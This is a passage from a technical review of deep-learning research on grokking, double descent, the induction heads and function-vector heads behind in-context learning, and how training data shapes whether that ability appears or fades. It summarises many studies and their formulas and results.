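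They use three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalises well, a somewhat slower overfitting pattern that generalises badly, and a slow pattern that generalises well and that the network eventually relies on. If the heuristic covers many examples, test accuracy rises, falls as overfitting takes over, and rises again. If the heuristic covers almost none and the slow pattern covers nearly all, the curve looks like grokking. Changing the coverage, c, of the heuristic and the slow pattern is enough to turn one curve into the other.

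Some evidence for the heuristic comes from a real network trained on modular division. Early in training, it learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly raises test accuracy above chance.

Davies and colleagues also propose that model size works like training time, which implies that grokking should appear as networks get larger. They trained transformers with different embedding sizes for 400,000 steps each. As size increased, the networks first fitted the training data, then generalised only at larger sizes. They had predicted this effect, which nobody had shown before. But a larger network may pass through the same stages in fewer steps, in which case the experiment does little to explain why fully trained models of different sizes differ.

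The bigger weakness is that the model is too flexible, with three patterns of four adjustable numbers each and no way to measure these twelve values before training. It also doesn't explain why weight decay can stop slow patterns from developing in double descent but speeds up grokking. Davies and colleagues can only speculate about the reason.

De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose that networks first fit the data quickly and then slowly compress what they have stored. They trained small transformers on modular division and on the group S₅. At around step 100,000 of the S₅ run, test accuracy began to rise, test loss began to fall for the second time, and the hidden layers began to lose information about the inputs. Test accuracy and test loss are calculated from the same answers, so the drop in information, which was measured separately,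 is better evidence than the two changing together. De Mello Koch and Ghosh present their idea as a plausible interpretation. The double descent they describe occurs over training steps, not model size.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* reports another parallel. During grokking, the effective number of parameters measured on training inputs diverges from the number measured on test inputs, much as it does past the peak in double descent.

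### Delayed generalisation without new features

The comparison is easier in linear regression because the features never change. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained a linear model to copy another linear model from n noiseless examples with p random features. The trained model generalised long after it had fitted the training data.

The delay comes from the singular values of the data matrix. Along a direction with singular value s, the error in the coefficients shrinks as exp(−2ηs²t/n), where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples. The training loss weights the squared error in that direction by s²/n, while the test loss gives it full weight. An error along a direction with a tiny singular value therefore hardly affects the training loss and takes very long to shrink, but it adds as much to the test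 loss as an equal error in any other direction.

With γ = p/n below 1, Levi and colleagues estimate the delay as

delay ≈ ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η(1 − √γ)²)

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 700 steps for γ = 0.5, 56,000 for γ = 0.9 and 10.5 million for γ = 0.99. The estimate counts a prediction as correct only if its squared error is below a small threshold. In this model, both losses fall smoothly, and accuracy jumps only because the test loss passes that threshold.

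*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) found delayed generalisation in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neurons. Adding meaningless dimensions to the inputs could lengthen the delay.

### One useful feature among many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solved a model that shows why useless dimensions matter. Each label y is +1 or −1. The input contains one core feature, equal to εy for some small ε, and p nuisance features z, which are random noise unrelated to the label. The model predicts

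f = uv(εy) + z · w

and training adjusts u, v and the list of weights w. Let θ = εuv, so that the perfect solution is θ = 1 and w = 0. On new data, the nuisance part is noise with standard deviation ‖w‖, so

test accuracy = Φ(θ/‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take 400 examples, 360 nuisance features, ε = 0.01 and no weight decay.

The model first fits the labels with the nuisance features because these are large compared with the core feature. By chance, 360 random features can reproduce about 90% of the variation in 400 labels, enough to classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly. At this point θ has barely moved, and test accuracy is close to 50%.

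The core feature then takes over slowly:

dθ/dt ≈ 2ε(1 − γ) θ(1 − θ)

Growth is slow because ε is small and the nuisance features have left only 10% of the variation (1 − γ) to learn from. It is also proportional to θ, which starts small.

As θ grows, the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Their norm is √(γ/(1 − γ)) = 3 at θ = 0, so test accuracy reaches 95% when θ/(3(1 − θ)) = 1.645, or θ = 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, that takes about 3,100 units of time, where a unit is one step at a learning rate of 1. In Gning and Dohmatob's simulations with this many examples and features, the measured times agreed with the formula.

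The early fit followed by slow growth resembles the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, but here the core feature is in the input from the start, so the model only has to amplify it.

### The shared threshold

The delay grows as the number of nuisance features approaches the number of examples. The table shows results for the same model with 400 examples, a very weak core feature, an initial θ of 0.01 and no weight decay.

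| Nuisance features | Training accuracy from them alone | Squared norm of their weights | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 84% | 1 | 1 (baseline) |
| 360 | 99.9% | 9 | 6 times as long |
| 395 | Nearly 100% | 79 | 57 times as long |

The squared norm is γ/(1 − γ), which is also the variance term in the risk formula for double descent when σ² = 1. The two match because the labels are pure noise with respect to the nuisance features, and fitting them magnifies that noise in the same way. In Levi and colleagues' regression, the factor 1/s², where s is a singular value, magnifies noise in the answers in the finished fit and also sets how long a direction takes to learn. The small singular values near p = n therefore cause both the peak and the long delay.

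In classification, the threshold can come earlier. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies logistic regression with one useful coordinate and many noisy ones. The critical ratio is γ = 1/2, above which the noisy coordinates alone can separate the training examples. The model eventually generalises perfectly below this ratio but never above it. Just below it, training can follow the overfitting solution for an arbitrarily long time before moving away from it.

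Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near an interpolation threshold. The mathematical results cover much less:

- Levi and colleagues' formula is an approximate derivation for noiseless Gaussian data, supported by simulations.
- Beck and colleagues prove what happens on each side of γ = 1/2 as the numbers of examples and features go to infinity, assuming that the useful coordinate has no noise.
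- Gning and Dohmatob prove that there is an extra delay as γ approaches 1 from below, provided that the core feature weakens fast enough and weight decay is weak or absent. Near the threshold, learning most of the core feature is not enough, because the nuisance weights are so large that even a small remainder spoils the predictions.

None of these proofs covers a deep network or a model that has to discover its features.

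A delay does not require a threshold either. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay in a linear classifier trained on two classes that were always separated by a fixed gap. When one class had more training points at the edge of the gap, those points pushed the decision boundary off centre, and the boundary took about a million epochs to recover. The delay appeared only on test points close to the boundary, and Vedantam and colleagues say this is not grokking in its usual form.

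### Where the comparison breaks down

In linear regression, the double descent peak and the grokking delay share a cause, but they are different quantities. The risk formula for double descent describes models that have finished training and does not include time, while the delay formula describes how long one model takes to finish. When the labels have no noise, the risk formula has no peak, but Levi and colleagues' delay remains.

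Grokking and double descent also differ beyond the threshold. In double descent, test error falls again there as models get larger. But in Levi and colleagues' model without weight decay, test loss levels off above zero once p exceeds n. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the nuisance features can fit the labels completely beyond the threshold, which leaves no training signal for learning the core feature, and test accuracy stays near 50%.

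In both grokking and double descent, many solutions fit the same training data and only some of them generalise. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proved an extreme case of this in noiseless regression with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. A small change in the penalty on the coefficients turns exact recovery of the truth into an error as large as that of always predicting zero, while the training error stays negligible. But a great many learning problems have solutions that fit equally well and generalise differently, and this predicts neither the peak in test error seen in double descent nor the delay before generalisation seen in grokking.

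Networks that grok modular addition have to build features such as waves, and supplying the waves removes the delay. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how features develop by studying the final layer separately from the earlier ones. They tracked how well the earlier layers separated the classes, and trained new output layers on the same features for comparison. On modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, the features improved gradually throughout training. Depending on the task and network, 5% to 50% of the features' improvement on test data came before test accuracy began to rise.

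The same measurements gave a different result for a case of grokking on handwritten digits from *Omnigrok* (2022), which used unusually large starting weights and only 1,000 training images. The features got worse during the delay, and ordinary training settings removed both the decline and the delay. Chou and colleagues also found worsening features in double descent over training time, in a network trained with label noise, and removing the noise removed the effect.

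Chou and colleagues call the digits example spurious. Its grokking disappears under other settings, but that is weak evidence, since their algorithmic tasks also had versions without grokking. The direction in which the features changed is better evidence. It suggests that the digits example has more in common with double descent from label noise than with modular addition, so examples that share a name do not necessarily share a mechanism.

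### The same delay with opposite remedies

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that linear regression with many more features than examples can fit its training data early and generalise only after a long delay. As in Musat's example of learning to add, only weight decay corrects the part of the random starting weights that the training examples don't affect, so the time to generalise is at least proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. With 100 examples, 1,000 features, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 1, the model fits its training data within about 1,500 steps but needs at least 12,000 to generalise.

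Gning and Dohmatob's model produces a similar delay, but the same changes affect it differently. The table gives the minimum time to generalise in Xu, Vardi and Safran's example and the predicted time to 95% test accuracy in the example with 360 nuisance features. Both times are in steps at a learning rate of 1.

| Change | Leftover random weights | Weak core feature |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0.0001) | 12,000 | 3,900 |
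| Ten times the weight decay | 1,200 | Never |
| Ten times the starting variance (for the core feature, ten times the starting θ) | 23,400 | 2,500 |
| Twice the training examples | 11,400 | Under 500 |

Weight decay hurts in the second model because a weak feature needs large weights. Without weight decay, the perfect solution has a squared norm of 200, while the nuisance weights that fit most of the labels have a squared norm of only 9. Varma and colleagues' circuit-efficiency account assumes the opposite, that the general solution has the smaller norm.

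Someone who knows only that a network grokked cannot tell whether to raise or lower the weight decay. If softmax collapse has stopped the learning, correcting the loss calculation may help more than either. The parameter norm helps distinguish the two linear models, since it falls during the delay in Xu, Vardi and Safran's model and rises in Gning and Dohmatob's.

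## Which parts of a transformer do in-context learning?

The label "in-context learning" also covers more than one ability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two. The first is few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues measured this in GPT-3. The second is predicting tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because the model has more text to go on.

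Olsson and colleagues studied the second, partly because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They averaged a simple score over many texts:

score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

A score of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). But a model could score well just by getting better at predicting names and phrases that a text repeats, so the score may not reflect few-shot learning.

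### Completing 7 4 9 7

After the sequence 7 4 9 7, a model that continues the pattern should predict 4, because 4 followed the earlier 7. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together.

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token to the vector at the current position. Each token now carries a mark of its predecessor. The second head, called the induction head, compares the current token with these marks:

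| Position | Token | Predecessor added by the first head | Match with the current 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | None | No |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | No |

The second head therefore puts most of its attention on position 2. It copies the token there, which raises the logit of 4.

The heads communicate only through the vectors at each position. The first head writes the predecessor along certain directions of the vector, and the second head's key weights read those directions. Before softmax, the second head's score for position j is roughly

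score(j) = x · W h(j)

where x is the vector of the current token, h(j) is what the first head wrote at position j, and W combines the second head's query and key weights. Training has to shape W so that the score is high when x and h(j) come from the same token. The value weights ignore the predecessor and read the token at position j itself.

An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this because the second head needs the first head's output. The circuit works for any tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues used this property to find induction heads in models too complicated to reverse-engineer. They gave each model a repeated random sequence of tokens and looked for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raise its logit (copying).

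More than one circuit can produce the behaviour that test detects. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method, in which the earlier head finds the first 7 and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position after it.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a two-layer model's loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output then lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so by the end of training those heads contributed almost nothing directly.

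### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads, and their scores never rose much.

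In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found a turning point at about the same stage by a different method. They took three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced every attention head with its average behaviour over a large body of text. This left the loss unchanged early in training but changed it from around the onset of induction, so by then the heads had begun to respond to particular texts in ways that affected the loss.

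The shared timing is only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues point out that heads in different layers may first learn to work together at this point, which would allow other mechanisms to form as well. Their largest models also had only about 15 snapshots each, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a single head could do induction. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the previous position's key into the current one:

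new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

where training sets s between 0 and 1. In 7 4 9 7, the key for 4 now contains a trace of the 7 before it, so the induction head no longer needs the first head. If induction drives the score, one-layer models should now show the abrupt improvement, and deeper models might show it earlier. Both happened. This is better evidence than the timing, though easier access to the previous token could have helped other computations too.

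Ablations gave the most direct evidence. In small models built only from attention layers, removing heads one at a time showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score. In small models that also had MLPs, the usual networks between attention layers, induction heads clearly contributed. Olsson and colleagues considered the evidence that these heads accounted for most of the score only suggestive, because attention layers and MLPs can produce an effect jointly.

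"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported no ablations for its full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For these models, the argument rested mainly on correlations, similarity to small models, and examples. In the largest model, some heads that passed the copying test also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3", where 3 labels any colour followed by a fruit, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These heads show that induction can extend beyond exact copying, but they don't show how much of in-context learning it accounts for.

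### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B) with its average over ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

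In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, the labels depended on the categories of two words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The examples for the word task did not reuse the query's words, so the model had to match categories. The table gives accuracy with ten examples; guessing would score 50%.

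| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The effect is large in Llama and smaller in InternLM2, although InternLM2 also lost 36 points on a four-category version of the word task.

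Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in the top 3% of heads cut Llama's accuracy to 58.7% and InternLM2's to 61.2%. InternLM2's accuracy was lower than when the same heads were removed altogether. The damage therefore seems to come from losing the induction pattern, not some unrelated function of these heads.

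They also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much accuracy ten examples add over none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment classification the cut was 113%, which means the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, however, removing the top heads did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

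The result extends to speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further trained on speech and text. The prompts paired written sentences with recordings, and the model had to speak a new sentence. Zeroing the 50 heads with the most prefix matching on speech caused what the results section calls a substantial drop in performance, while zeroing 50 random heads made only a small difference. The abstract describes the ability as completely removed. Half of the 50 prefix-matching heads were not among the top 50 for text, and zeroing only that half reduced performance about as much.

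In-context learning involves MLPs as well as attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from Pythia's 70-million-parameter model lowered its score on a copying task by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. An ablation can show that a model depends on a part, but it can't show that the part performs the task alone.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

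In few-shot learning, a model has to infer what the examples have in common. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small group of attention heads carries this information in a form that researchers can extract and reuse, which the paper calls a function vector.

To find the vector for a task such as giving antonyms, they first ran a model on many prompts with worked examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its earlier average. The head's effect is

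effect = P(right answer, with replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averaged each attention head's effect on the model's answers over many tasks and selected the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, it selected ten. The sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the antonym vector. Adding this vector about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a new prompt, makes the model produce antonyms.

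With no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector for each task raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model could already answer with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "every day", but with the English-to-French vector added, it wrote "tous les jours". When Todd and colleagues rebuilt each vector from the 100 words it most strongly promoted, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%, so a list of likely answers does not explain the vectors' effect.

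This intervention goes beyond an ablation because it produces a behaviour instead of removing one. Adding the vector in late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers computations in the layers that follow. But the intervention does not explain how those layers find the antonym or the translation.

### Which heads matter for few-shot learning?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found little overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. They compared the top 2% of heads on each measure in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector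 measure.

This correlation complicates earlier ablations, because removing the best induction heads may also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy with ten examples per task, on 19 tasks they had not used to identify the function-vector heads.

In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

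The ranking was different for the loss-based score. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Each kind of head therefore matters more for one of the two abilities called in-context learning.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. This very likely gives function-vector heads an advantage on few-shot tasks, even new ones.

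The choice of tasks may also explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks resemble antonyms or translation, where the model learned the answers in training and uses the prompt only to identify the task. With labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", the answer has to come from the prompt, so copying should matter more. Crosbie and Shutova's attention-blocking experiment doesn't settle the question. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking attention to those answers could disable either kind of head.

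*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in language models of three designs, trained on the same text. The first was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer, the second started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating blocks of layers, and the third ran its signal through one block twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning and induction heads mattered more for the loss-based score.

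They also measured the damage at each position in a text after removing 9% of the heads. The damage from losing induction heads grew with position, as expected of a copying mechanism, because later positions have more earlier matches to copy from. The damage from losing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends partly on how engineers build the model.

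Olsson and colleagues' broadest hypothesis was that induction heads perform most in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence preliminary. Their conclusion holds up well for small attention-only models and the loss-based score, but it was too strong for few-shot learning in large models. In their own data, the score after the abrupt change was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, whereas Brown and colleagues had found that larger models gain more from examples. The score was therefore unlikely to capture the ability that made GPT-3 notable.

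The newer categories may be too coarse as well. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which promote the demonstrated rule, and "cancellers", which work against it.

### From induction to function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt examined each of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

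Yin and Steinhardt suggest that a model first learns induction heads, which copy, and that some of these then develop into more abstract function-vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so induction may contribute more to few-shot learning early in training than in the finished model. The hypothesis does not explain the function-vector heads that never scored high on induction.

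A second possibility is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because they are doing several things. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them still substantially harms in-context learning.

Neither argument shows that a model needs induction heads to develop function vectors. The order of appearance is a correlation, like the timing that Olsson and colleagues first observed. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

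### Predicting failures

When a text breaks its own pattern, an induction head should promote the wrong token. Olsson and colleagues found an example in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". During the abrupt change in training, their model became worse at predicting "Potter" there and better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They noticed this after training the model rather than predicting it in advance, but the label "in-context learning" gives no reason to expect the model to get worse at predicting any token.

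The circuit also predicts that removing induction heads should most impair the model's ability to repeat a sequence in order. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by measuring the probability that the model followed one list item with the next. Removing 50 induction heads lowered that probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Removing a single head made little difference, so the model has many heads that can do the same job.

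When some heads are removed, a model's behavior depends on the heads that remain. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second type of induction head in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, one that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. Nonsense strings have no meaning to paraphrase, so copying them depends on the token-level heads.

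Predictions about function vectors are less reliable. Todd and colleagues tried to build a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list by adding and subtracting three others:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

With this vector, GPT-J got 60% right without examples, compared with 32% from ten examples. The same method for translating the last word into French got only 6%, compared with 45% from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that adding ordinary function vectors restored most few-shot accuracy in almost every model they tested, but not in Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model. After seeing this result, they suggested that the model's heads may be too small for its size.

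## When does in-context learning appear, and what rule does it follow?

Developers train language models only to predict the next token, and knowing which attention heads carry out in-context learning does not explain why those heads form during training. Experiments on small transformers show that in-context learning depends on the training data, and that a network can lose the ability after acquiring it.

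### Bursty and rare items

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, followed by a ninth for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could store the labels in its parameters, which is called in-weights learning. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times, so the network could also copy its label from the prompt. A second character also appeared three times, so picking the most common label would not work.

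Chan and colleagues used two tests to separate these strategies. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings each of two new characters and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character, which the model had to label, was not among the eight examples before it.

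A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did adding rotated and mirrored copies to reach 12,800. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many characters. This makes sense because a rare character is hard to memorise, but when it appears in bursts, the prompt still contains its label. More varied drawings of each character also helped, because they made memorising even harder.

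Language models have to do both kinds of learning. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, one network could do both if the frequency of characters followed Zipf's law, under which the item of rank r appears in proportion to 1/r. The network memorised the common characters and used the prompt for new ones. Many natural languages roughly follow Zipf's law.

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, never learned from the prompt on the same data. But Xie and colleagues found in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on a different synthetic dataset. In-context learning therefore does not always require a transformer.

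### An ability that fades

Earlier experiments of this kind stopped after about 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran similar ones for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. It is not obvious why the network switched, because copying from the prompt would have solved every training example.

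The fading also occurred when the researchers replaced the drawings with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. Making the networks deeper did not reliably prevent it. Using more characters or a moderately skewed distribution only delayed it.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared parameter norm, seemed to stop the fading for as long as the runs lasted, but too strong a penalty brought it back. Singh, Chan and colleagues infer that copying needs a smaller norm than storing labels. If so, the result fits the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, in which such a penalty favours the solution with the smaller norm. Without the penalty, the network moved in the opposite direction from grokking, from a general solution to a memorised one.

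Penalising only the attention layers did not prevent the fading, but penalising only the MLPs or only the layers that process images reduced it. Earlier work had found that MLPs store learned associations, so this result supports the idea that the two strategies compete. Each experiment had only two runs.

### How many training tasks?

A model could do well on prompts by recognising tasks it had already met. To separate recognition from learning, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples of the form

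y = w · x + noise

where x is a list of eight numbers and w, also eight numbers, defines the task. The inputs and noise were always new, but w came from a fixed set of M training tasks. The researchers then tested the network on values of w outside that set.

They compared its predictions with two ideal rules. The memorising rule, which assumes that w is one of the M training tasks, is optimal on those tasks. The general rule, ridge regression, is optimal when w can be any list drawn from a normal distribution.

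With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising rule and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the network away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, it moved the network closer, even though the memorising rule would still have given a lower training loss.

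A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. When Raventós and colleagues raised the dimension from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. The network therefore could not have been interpolating between a dense set of memorised tasks.

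### Updating over two tasks

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Each of their training documents stays on one underlying concept, so a model predicts later text better if it can infer that concept. When the model gets a prompt containing examples, it infers the concept they share.

Suppose that a model has met only two tasks, y = x and y = 2x, equally often. With a noise variance of 0.25, as in the regression experiments, Bayes' rule weights a task with slope w in proportion to

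exp(−2 Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)²)

The model then averages the two tasks' predictions using these weights. The table shows what happens when the prompt gives y = 1.6 and then y = 1.8, both for x = 1.

| Examples so far | Weight on y = x | Weight on y = 2x | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 4.5 |
| 1.6 | 40% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 1.6 and 1.8 | 17% | 83% | 5.5 |

The parameters stay fixed, and the examples only change how much weight each known task gets. This rule fails if the real task is y = 3x. After two examples with x = 1 and y = 3, the rule puts nearly all the weight on y = 2x and predicts 6 for x = 3 instead of 9. More examples cannot help, because the slope of its predictions can never exceed 2.

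Ridge regression has no such limit. With one input number, its slope is

w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + 0.25)

which gives 6/2.25 = 2.67 for the same two examples and a prediction of 8. This is also a Bayesian answer, but it starts from the assumption that slopes follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above their threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the optimal answer for the M tasks in the training set. The general rule is still Bayesian under a different prior, or starting assumption, so the disagreement is about which prior a network has and why. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to large language models by treating their outputs as inference over hidden concepts.

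### Fit against complexity

Why would a network learn the general rule when the memorising rule has a lower training loss, and why would it later switch? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, answer both questions with a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two rules, in which the memorising rule has weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and

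η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising rule's training loss is, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. The estimate of a rule's complexity is the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The memorising rule has to store every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

Early in training N is small, so the complexity penalty dominates and the network follows the general rule. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising rule outweighs the penalty, and the general ability fades. With more tasks, the memorising rule has a larger penalty and a smaller advantage in fit, so the switch comes later.

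Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn from draws. In each setting they fitted three parameters (α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK) on some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then predicted the network's outputs for the others. Across 72 sets of conditions, the formula explained 97% of the variance in regression outputs on average. For classification, the mean agreement was 0.92, and for the urn task, the mean rank correlation was 0.97.

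These scores somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy. When there are many tasks, the two rules give similar answers, so an error in the weights has little effect on the score. Checking the weights themselves is a better test, and the predicted weights had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with a separate measure of how close the network was to each rule.

They also derived three new predictions and tested them on the urn task:

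- The network should drift towards memorising along an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α), so the drift slows as training continues. It did so even with many tasks, contrary to the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that such networks only get closer to the general rule.
- Behaviour should change fastest where the two rules have equal weight, and it did.
- The switch should come at N\* = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)), which grows faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty alone would make the switch four times as late. The measured times followed the prediction except for the last two, which came later.

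To use the formula, researchers have to fit its constants to trained networks and know both rules beforehand. They also have to refit it when the network changes. For example, wider MLPs memorised more, and the formula matched this only with a smaller complexity exponent.

### One attention layer as one step of regression

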